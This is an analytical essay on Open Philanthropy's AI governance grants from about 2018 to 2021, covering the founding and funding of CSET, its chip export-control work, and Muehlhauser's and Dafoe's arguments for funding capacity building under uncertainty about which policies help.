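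Many of the later grants were on Danzig's themes. Good Ventures' *Center for Strategic and International Studies — AI Accident Risk and Technology Competition* records a planning grant of $118,307 in September 2020 to explore possible projects on AI accidents in the context of technological competition. Open Philanthropy also gave CISAC $67,000 and paid Rice, Hadley, Gates and Manuel $25,000 for the same purpose, which was a cheap way to find out which of the three institutions had good ideas.

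A second group of grants funded work on assurance, which means evidence that a system will behave as intended. Open Philanthropy paid RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the military, $30,751 so that Andrew Lohn could study the state of assurance methods for AI. It also paid Lohn $15,000 for a paper on the robustness of machine learning in safety-critical systems. The largest sum went to WestExec. Open Philanthropy's *WestExec — Report on Assurance in Machine Learning Systems* lists $540,000 to produce and distribute a report on how the Defense Department should test deep-learning systems and fund that work. The remaining security money from 2020 went to CNAS, which received $24,350 to explore possible governance projects. Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — AI and Security Projects* lists another $116,744 in October for work by Paul Scharre, who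 ran CNAS's technology programme when Danzig's report came out.

These purposes make it harder to say that Open Philanthropy preferred security institutions for their own sake. A funder that wants a report on how the Pentagon tests AI will probably hire people who know the Pentagon, whatever it thinks of security think tanks. Open Philanthropy may have chosen the topics before it chose institutions to host the work.

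Nearly all of the security money went to CSET, which received $55 million. The eight other security grants from 2018 to 2020 totaled about $1.3 million, less than UCLA's law school received in one gift in 2017. Without CSET, the security grants would look like a series of small experiments, much like the academic grants before them.

The list also leaves out the applications that Open Philanthropy turned down and the institutions it never approached. It said that its spending in this area depended heavily on staff time and on which opportunities it happened to find. Luke Muehlhauser investigated at least seven of the ten security grants, so the pattern may partly reflect whom he knew and what interested him. The share also depends on the 90% cut-off. None of the other 15 grants on the list went to a security or foreign-policy institution, so including them lowers the share from 13 of 22 to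 13 of 37.

### Whether security work feeds the race

Open Philanthropy hoped that better advice would make arms races less likely, but paying people to write about AI as a security problem could have the opposite effect. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Lancaster University who has criticised military uses of AI since the 1980s, made the underlying argument in *AI and National Security* (Hendrix, 2021), an interview with Justin Hendrix of the website Tech Policy Press. She said that people treat arms races as natural events, when talk of a race and the investment that follows help to create one. Once officials believe they are in a race, she argued, they see more spending as necessary, and nobody asks how both sides could de-escalate. They treat weaknesses in the technology as reasons to invest more in it. They also automate more weapons because they expect AI to speed up war, and the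 automation then speeds it up.

Suchman was criticising the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Congress created the commission in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it. Suchman did not mention Open Philanthropy, but one of the commissioners was Matheny, whom Open Philanthropy had backed to make security policy more cautious.

Suchman's first complaint was that the commission took for granted that security comes from military dominance and that dominance now depends on AI. This is close to Danzig's complaint about the military, and it gives Open Philanthropy's diagnosis some of the outside support it lacked, from someone with little sympathy for the defence establishment. Danzig's remedy was for the United States to pursue superiority more carefully, but Suchman doubts that global dominance makes Americans safer at all.

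Scharre's work shows how the problem can arise even when a writer is trying to discourage talk of a race. In CNAS's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he argued that military competition over AI does not meet the usual definition of an arms race, and he quoted the researcher Heather Roff's view that the phrase misrepresents what countries are doing. AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. He warned that believing in a race could lead countries to cut corners on testing. But he also described what happened to countries that industrialised late, which a general could easily take as a reason to race. Europe's share of world manufacturing rose from about a quarter in 1790 to 62% in 1900, while China's fell from about a third to 6%, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80% of the world's land.

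Open Philanthropy had just argued that chasing superiority could make arms races worse. Oddly, its list of risks for the CSET grant did not include the possibility that a new security think tank might encourage this. The list did include the risk that drawing attention to AI and security might lead to premature regulation, which Karnofsky had also feared in 2016.

The best defence of the grants is that security officials were going to make decisions about AI anyway. Scharre's *Killer Apps* (CNAS, 2019) described the mood. In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that the leader in AI would rule the world, and China set itself the goal of leading by 2030. By April 2019 more than a dozen governments had announced national AI initiatives, and the Defense Department had published an AI strategy. None of this depended on Open Philanthropy's money. 80,000 Hours also expected the American security community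 to become involved in developing advanced AI, because it would have so many military uses. By 2021 Open Philanthropy was itself forecasting who would make the key decisions.

If that is right, the useful comparison is between officials whose advisers worry about accidents and those whose advisers don't. Karnofsky had made the same kind of argument about regulation in 2016, but the evidence that governments were already competing over AI was much stronger.

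There is also some evidence of what the advisers said. In 2019 Scharre argued that a rush to deploy unsafe systems was a greater danger than falling behind. The same year Toner testified to a congressional commission that looked for risks in America's dealings with China. She said AI research was too open and widely shared for the government to keep inside its borders as it might a rocket design. The commission was inclined towards restrictions, and she used her access to argue against a crude version of them. Neither case shows that officials decided anything differently as a result.

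The grant that most directly answers Suchman came later and was smaller. Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Risks from Militarized AI* records $101,187 in September 2021 for a working group of experts from the United States, Russia, China and Europe to look into confidence-building measures, which are steps states take to avoid miscalculation and conflict. This is close to Danzig's recommendation that America plan for accidents together with its opponents. Open Philanthropy later gave CNAS about 50 times as much, $5,149,398 over three years, for work on AI policy and governance in general.

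Danzig's ideas have also helped people who argue against racing. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) borrows his phrase "technology roulette" to argue that a race to build superintelligence would defeat itself. States would race because they expect such a system to give its owner a decisive military advantage. But losing control of a system that powerful would leave the state that built it, and everyone else, extremely vulnerable. The argument does not require any particular estimate of how likely loss of control is.

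Danzig now puts more weight on speed. In July 2025 he told ChinaTalk that the Defense Department knew about AI well enough and needed "to get out of bed". He was thinking mainly of cybersecurity, where whoever first uses AI well can plant weaknesses in an opponent's systems and repair their own software before others attack it. He still expected rivals to catch up quickly, which in 2018 had been part of his case that superiority does not bring security. By 2025 he also saw it as a reason to hurry, because even a short lead can be critical for a country that knows how to use it.

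He still worried about accidents. He asked how a government would tell a deliberate AI cyberattack from a system that had run out of control, and he warned that fear of losing a competition can lead countries to do bad things. He had accepted the pursuit of superiority all along, and AI had improved enormously in seven years, so the change in his views does not have to mean that the security world had captured him. But Karnofsky had worried in 2013 about this kind of change in a grantee's views.

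## 2019: the grant that founded CSET

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to start the think tank CSET at Georgetown University. It was Open Philanthropy's largest grant up to then. Most of the earlier governance grants had paid for a scholar, a report or a series of seminars, but this one paid for a whole staff before anyone had decided what the staff would recommend.

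### The case for paying for advice

Open Philanthropy expected that if AI research kept moving quickly, people would increasingly demand government action. Governments might respond with major spending or with regulation, and either could greatly change how much good or harm AI does. But the effects would depend on details that were hard to foresee in 2019. Open Philanthropy concluded that good information and advice could be key, and it wanted people in Washington who could provide them.

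A licensing rule for powerful AI systems might work well if only three companies can build such systems and a reliable test can pick out the dangerous ones, but it might do only harm if anyone can build them and no such test exists. In 2019 nobody knew which situation Congress would face, so a campaign for or against licensing would have been a gamble. Experts who had followed the technology for several years would have a better chance of telling Congress which situation it was in.

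A funder that can't tell which policies are good also can't check whether its advisers will recommend good ones, so Open Philanthropy had to judge CSET by its people. It looked at what they knew, whether officials trusted them and how seriously they took the risks.

Robert Wiblin raised a different problem when he and Harris interviewed Helen Toner, CSET's director of strategy, in July 2019. Government is so chaotic, he suggested, that even someone who understands an issue very well may be unable to predict the effects of their advice. Toner agreed that this was a good argument against grand plans with many steps, and thought a grand AI strategy would be "kind of dicey" even if the government could carry it out. But agencies were going to act on AI anyway, and the officials in charge were too busy to study every topic they handled. CSET could help their actions have the effects they intended.

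This is a good defence of competent advice, but it doesn't fully justify the grant, because officials can have the wrong goals. Danzig had argued in *Technology Roulette* that security officials cared too much about superiority. If he was right, helping them pursue their existing goals more efficiently could make matters worse, and CSET's staff would also have to change what some officials wanted.

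### Matheny and his staff

Open Philanthropy was confident in CSET largely because of its first director, Jason Matheny. He had run the intelligence research agency IARPA from 2015 to 2018 and co-chaired the task force that wrote the government's 2016 plan for AI research. He also sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence.

To check his reputation, Open Philanthropy talked to leaders in defence, intelligence and policymaking. It concluded that they respected him and thought him well informed. It didn't name them, because the conversations were on background and were effectively reference checks. Employers usually take references this way, but outsiders therefore can't examine one of the main grounds for a $55 million grant.

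Matheny also shared much of Open Philanthropy's outlook. He had worked for many years in global health, contributed to a World Bank publication on disease control in developing countries, and co-founded New Harvest, a nonprofit that promotes meat grown from animal cells. Open Philanthropy saw this work as a sign that he was interested in doing as much good as possible with limited resources, and believed that he combined this interest with government experience "to a unique degree". It described CSET as the best chance it could expect for some time to fill one of the most important gaps in its work on AI. This explains the timing, since there was no particular bill to influence in January 2019, but a recent head of IARPA with these interests was available, which was unlikely to happen often.

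Most of the senior staff had government experience too. Dewey Murdick, the director of data science, had been a programme manager at IARPA and deputy chief scientist at the Department of Homeland Security. William Hannas had analysed Chinese science and technology for the CIA. Michael Sulmeyer had worked on arms control and cyber policy at the Pentagon, and Jamie Baker had been chief judge of the appeals court for the armed forces. This experience is good evidence that officials would listen to CSET, but weaker evidence that its staff would worry about accidents, the main thing Open Philanthropy wanted officials to hear about.

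Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy as a senior research analyst, and her job there included advising grantmakers and policymakers about AI. She then spent nine months in Beijing studying Chinese AI before she helped set up CSET. CSET's management therefore included someone who knew the funder's concerns, but Open Philanthropy was also partly judging a project run by a former colleague. CSET's staff reviewed Open Philanthropy's public explanation of the grant before it appeared, so it is best read as an account that both sides accepted.

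Matheny said in Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown* that demand for policy analysis of AI had grown much faster than the supply. Georgetown beat several other leading universities to host the centre, partly because of its place in Washington's policy world. Its name gave the centre a respectability that new organisations lack. Toner thought the name also reassured recruits who might otherwise have hesitated to join an organisation that was still working out what it was doing.

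### What CSET set out to do

Open Philanthropy listed three goals for CSET:

- assess developments in important technologies around the world, especially in countries of interest to American policymakers;
- write reports and briefings for those policymakers, with practical options;
- train staff, students, faculty and affiliates for important policy jobs.

None of these commits CSET to a view about what the government should do. Open Philanthropy also published no targets that an outsider could check after five years.

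Toner treated training as one of CSET's two main purposes, alongside research. She said very few people understood machine learning in detail and could also talk to an undersecretary of defence about the problems he faced every day. CSET mainly wanted early-career research fellows with a graduate degree and a couple of years of research experience, and hoped they would later take government jobs. On this view, a report that nobody reads can still be worth paying for if the author learns enough from writing it.

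CSET's research relied on a large data science team, which collected publicly available papers, investment records, job advertisements and résumés. Analysts used this material to study questions such as where AI researchers train and work. The bet was that intelligence agencies had neglected it because it was public. Two outside fellows who worked at leading AI labs helped catch technical mistakes. A typical project took several months and produced a long report and a shorter, more readable version. Toner noted that a new report was also a good excuse to meet with officials.

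CSET let those officials influence its choice of topics. In 2019 they mostly wanted to know about competition with China, so much of CSET's early work was about that. Toner said that if machine learning faded from relevance as blockchain had, CSET would move on to another technology, perhaps quantum computing.

This flexibility helps a think tank keep its audience, but it fits awkwardly with the reason for the grant. Open Philanthropy had come to the subject because of transformative AI. When Wiblin asked about future systems that could reason generally and learn new tasks as people do, Toner said the topic was "not really something that's in our wheelhouse". She found such systems interesting to read about on weekends but didn't consider them in her day job, because CSET wanted its work to bear on decisions in the near future.

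There is a reasonable defence of this approach. Toner described Washington as sceptical of general AI, and a new think tank that told officials in 2019 to prepare for it might have lost their attention immediately. CSET could build a reputation on narrower questions and use it later. But the plan works only if the staff eventually turn to general AI, and an organisation that picks its topics by listening to officials might never do so.

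### Immigration, standards and a coronavirus database

CSET's first recommendations were modest. Before Toner testified in 2019 to the congressional commission on risks from China, the commission's staff sent her questions. The questions were so close to CSET's existing projects that she took many of her answers from colleagues' draft reports. She also gave the commission a chart of where inventors move. By her rough reading, the United States gained about 190,000 more inventors than it lost, while China lost about 50,000 more than it gained. She had no such chart for AI researchers but guessed that the pattern would be similar.

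If so, America's main advantage in AI was that talented foreigners wanted to live there, and the obvious policy was to let more of them in. Toner knew that any immigration bill would probably get stuck in Congress, so a CSET fellow looked for changes that agencies could make without new legislation, including to how they process work visas and green cards. This kind of help is useful because an official may already agree that the country should attract more AI researchers but have no time to find out which form or rule is in the way.

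When the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, asked for comments on AI standards, CSET also proposed a national test bed for evaluating AI products and technical standards for safety and reliability. Of the early recommendations, these proposals came closest to addressing the accidents that worried Open Philanthropy. Toner expected institutions around the world to adopt such standards once somebody had written them, but thought writing them would be very hard.

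In March 2020 researchers were publishing papers on the new coronavirus faster than anyone could read them, and the White House science office wanted a collection that computers could search and analyse. CSET's *New National Online Coronavirus Resource* describes how Murdick led a team that worked on it at the office's request. CSET worked with the Allen Institute for AI, Microsoft, the National Library of Medicine and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, where Murdick used to work. The first release had more than 29,000 articles, 13,000 of them with full text. Murdick hoped that machine-learning researchers would use it to answer important questions about the disease.

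No one could have written this project into a grant agreement in January 2019. CSET could help because it already employed data scientists and had a director of data science whom the White House was willing to ask. The database had little to do with the dangers of advanced AI, though it probably made CSET better known among officials who would later deal with those dangers.

### Controls on chipmaking tools

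CSET's researchers came much closer to a definite policy in their work on computer chips. Khan and Flynn (2020) argued in *Maintaining China’s Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* that China could build advanced chip factories only if the United States, Japan and the Netherlands kept selling it chipmaking machines.

Saif Khan worked out the policy the following January in a CSET brief, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2021). China was spending about $15 billion a year subsidizing its chip industry, but Khan showed that of an initial $12.7 billion, 65% went to factories and only 8% to manufacturing equipment and materials. Even if the factories succeeded, they would probably still depend on foreign suppliers.

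Khan therefore wanted the United States and its allies to refuse export licences by default for the most advanced chipmaking tools. He was especially concerned with two kinds of photolithography machine, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. If China couldn't get them, it would have to keep importing its best chips, and the exporting countries could decide who received them. Khan wanted those countries to keep selling chips for peaceful commercial uses but block sales for uses such as military AI, nuclear weapons design and surveillance. He also advised against unilateral US controls on anything China could buy elsewhere.

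This is consistent with Toner's advice to the commission. She had said that the government could not keep AI research inside America's borders, but that export controls make sense when a government can restrict the technology and researchers accept that it should. A photolithography machine is a physical object that very few companies can make, so it is much easier to control than an idea in a published paper. Khan also agreed with her about people, and wanted to revise the rules that treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in an American lab as an export, so that foreign engineers could work in the American chip industry.

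The brief is harder to reconcile with Danzig's argument. Khan wrote that by controlling the production of advanced chips, the United States and its allies could ensure safe and ethical use of the technologies that rely on them. Danzig thought that American systems would have accidents too, and keeping chips from China does nothing to prevent those. Khan shared Danzig's concern about arms races, but he worried that China would start them and did not dwell on whether American controls might too.

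In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended a plan very similar to Khan's. Paul van Gerven, in *US report recommends sinking more ASML exports to China*, reported that the commission wanted the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to deny licences for advanced chipmaking tools by default. It singled out the same two kinds of machine as Khan, and only the more advanced kind was restricted at the time.

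The timing suggests that CSET influenced the recommendation, and Matheny was one of the commissioners, but others were also thinking about chips, so it may not have come from CSET. Toner, who still worked at CSET, was more definite in a 2025 interview with Wiblin, saying that CSET had been influential in the analysis behind the controls the United States later imposed, though she thought the strategy had since become muddled. CSET also sent its chip supply chain data and policy recommendations directly to the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls.

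Open Philanthropy did not mention export controls when it explained the grant in 2019. Two years later CSET had a detailed proposal for them, with data to support it and an audience that could act on it. This is good evidence that a centre can start without an agenda and still be useful to policymakers. It is much weaker evidence that the centre will make the world safer, because that depends on whether the controls were a good idea.

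### The reservations about timing and regulation

Open Philanthropy published its doubts together with its case for the grant. It thought the grant might be too early because the benefits and risks of advanced AI were speculative and poorly understood, so CSET might have nothing useful to tell anyone.

Demand for CSET's work turned out to be strong. In ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, Toner recalled that people responded to the founders' plan for an organisation devoted to emerging technology and national security by asking, "A whole organization? Like, four people?" By August 2021 CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published over 120 reports. It reported that the White House, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the Congressional Research Service had all cited its work. The citations show that people found the research worth reading, but not that it changed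 anyone's decisions.

But Open Philanthropy's doubt was about advice on *advanced* AI, and CSET's early reports mostly answered questions about the present. Researchers could study visas and supply chains without understanding how a transformative system would behave. So we can't tell from those reports whether useful advice on such systems was possible in 2019. The work on chips did turn out to matter for advanced AI, because developers need enormous numbers of chips to train the leading models.

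Open Philanthropy also worried that CSET might prompt premature regulation by drawing attention to AI and security. It believed that CSET's staff shared its caution, and their early advice supports this. They didn't ask the government to license AI developers or ban any kind of model. A test bed and technical standards can help companies without being mandatory, and the immigration proposals would have removed restrictions.

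The chip proposal is the exception. Open Philanthropy had said it worried about heavy government involvement in AI as well as regulation, and banning the sale to China of the machines it needs to make advanced chips is heavy involvement by most standards. But since 2015 Open Philanthropy had been discussing a different kind of involvement, rules that would slow down AI companies at home. A think tank whose audience worked in national security was more likely to propose restrictions on a rival country than on American companies.

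### Matheny's departure and the 2021 grants

In its most specific reservation, Open Philanthropy wrote that if Matheny left, it would need to reconsider its support for CSET and whether it still agreed with CSET's plans. He left a little over two years into the five-year grant. On 8 March 2021 CSET announced on Twitter that he was joining the Biden administration, and Nextgov's *Biden's Latest Tech Appointments* (2021) described him as CSET's former director. He took senior technology and security posts at the National Security Council and the White House science office.

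His move was a setback for CSET, but it also served one of CSET's goals, which was to prepare people for important policy jobs like the one its director had just taken. Any organisation that trains people for government will keep losing the people it depends on, and will lose them sooner if it trains them well. Open Philanthropy had listed the goal and the risk on the same page without connecting them.

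Murdick took over, first as interim director and then as director. Open Philanthropy had given CSET another $8 million in January 2021, about two months before the announcement about Matheny. In August, five months after the announcement, Open Philanthropy recommended $38.92 million more over three years for general support. In its short description of the August grant, it mentioned neither Matheny nor his successor. Open Philanthropy's staff may well have decided privately that CSET no longer needed Matheny, but they did not publish their reasons. They would have had far more to go on than in 2019, because CSET now had two years of reports and a larger staff.

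Murdick told The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, that the first grant "was basically a risk" and that the new money was validation. But the renewal is only partly independent evidence, since Open Philanthropy had also made the first grant and had reason to want CSET to succeed.

Open Philanthropy also kept supporting Matheny after he became president of RAND. It gave RAND $5.5 million to spend at his discretion, citing his work at CSET among its reasons. In September 2025 Toner succeeded Murdick as head of CSET, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director*, and she has since taken the job permanently. With a former Open Philanthropy analyst in charge, CSET and its main funder seem more likely to agree too easily than to drift apart.

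The three grants come to $101.92 million (55 + 8 + 38.92). In August 2021 CSET announced on its website that Open Philanthropy was increasing its grant by $42 million, which would bring CSET's total funding to more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025. This was evidently the August grant, not a fourth one. But $42 million is about $3 million more than Open Philanthropy's figure for August, and about $5 million less than the January and August grants together. Neither organisation appears to have explained the difference. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) puts Open Philanthropy's support at $97 million, which equals the original $55 million plus the $42 million, without the January grant.

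A few other funders joined. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University For The CyberAI Program* records a $2 million grant in November 2019 for a team working on AI and cybersecurity, including the risk of accidents in cyber operations. The foundation added $3 million in March 2022. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation gave the same programme $250,000 and later another $500,000, according to CSET, and the Public Interest Technology University Network also contributed.

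The Hewlett and McGovern grants together come to less than $6 million. Murdick said CSET's funding let researchers work on the most important topics without tying them to short-term deliverables, which few think tanks can offer. Nearly all of that funding came from Open Philanthropy, so CSET's freedom to choose its own questions depended on one funder's continued approval.

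## 2020: the argument from not knowing which policies help

By December 2020 Open Philanthropy had been funding work on AI governance for several years but had said little publicly about how the grants fitted together. Luke Muehlhauser, who led this work, then explained the reasoning in a post for Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky and Dewey had defended capacity building by arguing that political openings are unpredictable and that hardly anyone was qualified to work on the subject. Muehlhauser added that even if Open Philanthropy could get a policy adopted, it often couldn't tell whether the policy would make things better or worse.

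### Sign uncertainty

His argument is about intermediate goals, such as tighter regulation, that a funder pursues because they may improve the outcome of transformative AI. A funder may doubt that anyone can reach such a goal. It may also not know whether reaching the goal would do good or harm, which is called sign uncertainty.

Muehlhauser gave two examples. Tighter AI regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, but it might also give an advantage to developers in countries that typically have lower safety standards and are less willing to cooperate. Speeding up AI development in general might help, because faster economic growth could make politics less of a fight over who gets what. But it would leave less time to develop and test the safeguards that transformative AI needs.

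In 2016 Karnofsky had objected to regulating the AI of the day, which he thought posed few risks. Muehlhauser was asking about long-run catastrophic risk, and he left the question open. Research could settle some of it. Economists have studied whether strict rules drive other industries abroad, and the answer for AI depends partly on where the chips, engineers and customers are. It is much harder to find out whether economic growth makes rival powers get along better, and a funder could easily wait decades for an answer.

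Muehlhauser had encountered sign uncertainty (not knowing whether an action would help or harm) more often in governance than in grants to machine-learning researchers for technical safety work, though he thought some of those grants had it too.

### What a chance of harm does to a grant

He illustrated the problem with two imaginary grants of $1 million. One has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit and otherwise achieves nothing. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, so each unit costs $25,000. The other has the same 40% chance of success, but also a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm:

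(0.4 × 100) + (0.2 × −100) + (0.4 × 0) = 20 units

Each unit now costs $50,000, even though the grant is twice as likely to do great good as great harm. The price rises faster as the risk grows. With a 30% chance of harm, the grant is worth 10 units, at $100,000 each. With a 40% chance, it is worth nothing.

A risk of backfiring especially weakens the case for long shots. The 2016 example of hits-based giving was a grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths, and a 10% chance of causing 5,000 deaths would cancel its whole value. A funder who makes many such bets can tolerate many that achieve nothing but very few that backfire. Muehlhauser made the same general point and said it was no different from normal cost-benefit analysis.

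An uncertain goal can still be worth pursuing. The riskier grant is still worth 20 units, and a funder willing to pay $60,000 a unit should make it. Muehlhauser claimed that sign uncertainty often pushed a goal below the benefit per dollar that Open Philanthropy was looking for. But Open Philanthropy was still working out that threshold for its longtermist grants, and he did not estimate the odds for regulation or any other real goal. Outsiders therefore can't check how many goals fell below the threshold, or by how much.

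### What it funded instead

Open Philanthropy wanted companies and governments to put good governance ideas into practice. Since it could rarely say which ideas were good, it tended to fund four kinds of work:

- research on how AI may develop, which capabilities could transform the world and which intermediate goals would help, for example at GovAI;
- research and advocacy for the few intermediate goals it had already come to favour;
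- field building, such as scholarships and advice on careers in AI policy;
- training and advice for governments and companies.

Only the advocacy requires a funder to know already which policies help. The research is meant to identify them, and the field building and advice are meant to be useful whichever policies turn out to help. Muehlhauser counted people, institutions, professional networks and ways of certifying expertise as parts of the field.

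On Open Philanthropy's website he also listed work that he suspected had already improved the odds of a good outcome, regardless of who had funded it or whether its authors cared about transformative AI. The list included Danzig's and Scharre's writing on accidents, several newsletters, and the Wilson Center's seminars, whose audience included some members of Congress. He presumed that each had helped only very slightly, and he typically had some doubt about whether it had helped or done harm.

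The list also included Saif Khan's analysis of semiconductor supply chains. A month later, Khan published an argument for denying China the most advanced chipmaking tools. A funder that pays only for better information can therefore end up supporting a specific policy without judging whether it is good.

### Assurance, a goal it had already chosen

Muehlhauser had no concrete list of favoured goals because his views were still changing as he learned more, but he did name one. He wanted better methods of assurance and wider awareness of how hard it is to be highly confident that an advanced AI system will behave as intended. He cited two works that Open Philanthropy had helped fund.

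One was *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn 2020), by Andrew Lohn, who had moved from RAND to Georgetown. It compared AI with the standards that engineers use for aircraft, cars and other systems whose failure can kill people. In aviation, the most critical systems should fail no more than about once in a billion hours, while the loosest standard allows a failure every thousand hours. The best image classifiers of 2020 got more than one picture in a hundred wrong, even with five guesses at each and pictures much like those in their training data. A system that classifies ten images a second makes 36,000 judgements an hour, so to fail only once in a thousand hours it would have to be right about 99.999997% of the time. The loosest standard for cars is a thousand times stricter than the loosest one for aviation.

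Lohn also tested the common belief that AI is brittle, meaning that it works very well within certain limits and breaks down outside them. He found that performance declined gradually as inputs became less familiar, at a rate sometimes comparable to people's. He wanted engineers to design systems that stay safe when an AI component fails, and to test them on the unfamiliar inputs they would meet in use. Designers can sometimes build a reliable system from less reliable parts, for instance by adding an independent backup or letting a person step in.

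This goal looked safer than regulation. Knowing how often a system fails is useful to almost anyone deciding whether to use it, and better testing methods don't give foreign developers an obvious advantage.

The other work, a report on military AI that Open Philanthropy had commissioned from WestExec, shows that it can also be unclear whether assurance does good or harm. Michèle Flournoy, Gabrielle Chefitz and Avril Haines wrote the report. According to CSET's *Building Trust Through Testing*, they argued that robust testing would make people trust these systems more and so speed up their deployment. ITEA's *ONLINE Issues* (2020), a publication for professional testers, counted 11 recommendations. Those mentioned in CSET's *Former national security leaders want DOD to work more collaboratively* include new testing teams and ways for Congress to help pay for testing tools. At the time, some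 people predicted that Flournoy would run the Pentagon if Joe Biden won the election.

Muehlhauser had just used faster AI development as an example of a goal that might be good or bad, and faster deployment of military AI, though different, raises much the same question. If Lohn was right about failure rates, honest tests would keep most AI systems out of critical uses, and the recommendations might slow the Pentagon down. The recommendations would be more worrying if commanders under pressure to field new weapons stopped thinking about accidents once a system passed a test.

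Open Philanthropy also supported a more cautious project on the same subject. Good Ventures records a grant of $309,441 to the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, for research on machine learning in safety-critical settings. The National Academies asked a committee to describe the state of the art and identify useful research, but not to make recommendations.

### When waiting beats acting

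Uncertainty about whether a policy would help or harm makes it less attractive, but that alone doesn't make capacity building a better use of the money. The following example, which uses invented numbers rather than Open Philanthropy's, shows what else has to be true.

Suppose a policy has a 60% chance of being worth +100 units and a 40% chance of being worth −100. Pushing it through now is worth

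(0.6 × 100) − (0.4 × 100) = 20 units.

The funder could instead pay experts to study the policy, and act only if they conclude that it is good. Call the chance that their verdict is right *a*, and assume it is the same for good and bad policies. The experts then approve a good policy with probability 0.6*a* and a bad one with probability 0.4(1 − *a*), so waiting is worth

60*a* − 40(1 − *a*) = 100*a* − 40 units.

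This assumes that the experts are available when needed, that their verdict arrives before the decision, and that people use it well. If *r* is the chance that all three hold, and nothing happens otherwise, then waiting is worth *r* × (100*a* − 40), and it is the better choice if that is more than 20.

| Chance the verdict is right (*a*) | Value of waiting if *r* = 1 | *r* needed to beat acting now |
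|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 60 | more than 1/3 |
| 0.8 | 40 | more than 1/2 |
| 0.6 | 20 | waiting never wins |

The threshold of one half is harder to reach than it may sound. If the capacity has an 80% chance each of existing, being well used and being in time, and these are independent, *r* is only 0.512. Waiting then beats acting now by about half a unit.

The result also depends on how uncertain the funder is initially. If a policy is equally likely to do good or harm, acting now has an expected value of zero, and a verdict only slightly more accurate than a coin toss justifies waiting. In Muehlhauser's example, great good was twice as likely as great harm. With those odds and a verdict that is right 80% of the time, waiting is better only if *r* is more than about 0.71. So his argument is strongest for goals that seem about as likely to do harm as good, and much weaker for those a funder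 already thinks are probably good.

Waiting is harder to justify for policies that governments can easily undo. In the original example, suppose that repeal would limit the harm to 50 units. Acting now is then worth 40 and waiting for an 80% reliable verdict is worth at most 44, so waiting is better only if *r* is above 0.9. A funder could therefore reasonably support a two-year trial of a reporting rule while holding back from a treaty or a new agency.

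In these terms, research on intermediate goals is meant to raise *a*, and field building and advice are meant to raise *r*. Muehlhauser estimated neither. In 2021 he reported that strategic clarity, meaning knowing enough to say which intermediate goals are worth pursuing, had hardly improved. To help improve it, Open Philanthropy later commissioned the *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* from Rethink Priorities, a think tank. In October and November 2022, Rethink Priorities asked 229 people knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance how they would feel about funding for each of 53 possible goals, and 107 responded. The survey is a sensible way to find out where experts agree, but their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right if most of them have learned the same few arguments from each other.

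### Dafoe's assets

Allan Dafoe, whose work Open Philanthropy had funded since 2017, explained more fully why capacity might be worth having before anyone knows what to do with it. In a 2020 essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, he described research as having its impact in two stages. Researchers first build up assets, and later a chief executive, general, diplomat or head of state draws on them to make an important decision. These assets include technical solutions, but also competent advisers whom the decision-maker already trusts.

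Dafoe contrasted this with what he called the product model, in which research is valuable mainly because it answers a specific question. That model suits work on a vaccine. He guessed that in AI governance only about 20% of the value comes from the research product and the rest from growing the field, as specialists in other subjects start to think about AI, thoughtful people gain authority, and junior researchers get training and jobs. He thought the product mattered more in technical safety research, but still accounted for less than half of the value.

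He thinks most researchers should still try to write good papers, because that is how they gain competence and authority. Governments similarly award grants for basic science mostly on the merits of the research, but justify the spending partly by the trained people and new businesses that come out of it.

His main example was international control of AI. He predicted that anyone who tried to write a plan many years in advance would almost certainly fail, because the right plan depends on who is ahead, what the dangers are and which parts of AI development governments can control. But he believed he had learned a great deal by thinking about the problem and could apply it to whatever situation came up.

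He wanted these experts to come from many fields because he was also unsure what kind of AI to prepare for. If one company suddenly builds a system far more intelligent than people, how careful that company is matters most. If AI instead spreads through the economy as electricity did, the danger may come from cheap surveillance or from sensors that let one country find another's nuclear submarines, and addressing it would take quite different experts.

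Dafoe compared the problem to the control of nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, and helped the physicist Leo Szilard see early that the world would need to control them. But the negotiations of 1945 and 1946 depended on details Wells could not have foreseen, including espionage, disputes over Eastern Europe and the personalities involved. The most serious plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, relied on technically brilliant people such as Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, almost stopped the plan, and Dafoe thought Bernard Baruch then distorted it and argued for it poorly.

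This supports Dafoe's claim that plans written decades ahead don't survive. It is less encouraging about capacity, because the world had excellent experts in 1946 and still did not get international control. In terms of the example above, *r* was low even though *a* may have been high.

The 80% figure is Dafoe's guess, and his own group would benefit if funders believed it. Muehlhauser was also among the people Dafoe thanked for their input, so the two accounts are not independent. But Dafoe included a caveat that a purely self-interested author might have left out: the product model becomes more appropriate as a problem comes into focus, grows urgent and needs a written solution. A funder who accepted his reasoning in 2020 should therefore expect to put more money into specific proposals later.

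### Capacity can do harm too

Dafoe's assets have the same problem as Muehlhauser's policies. An expert with authority and powerful friends can promote a harmful policy more successfully than someone without them. Open Philanthropy had already taken this kind of risk with its 2017 grant to OpenAI, which it counted partly as governance work. OpenAI later became a leading developer of the technology that Open Philanthropy was worried about.

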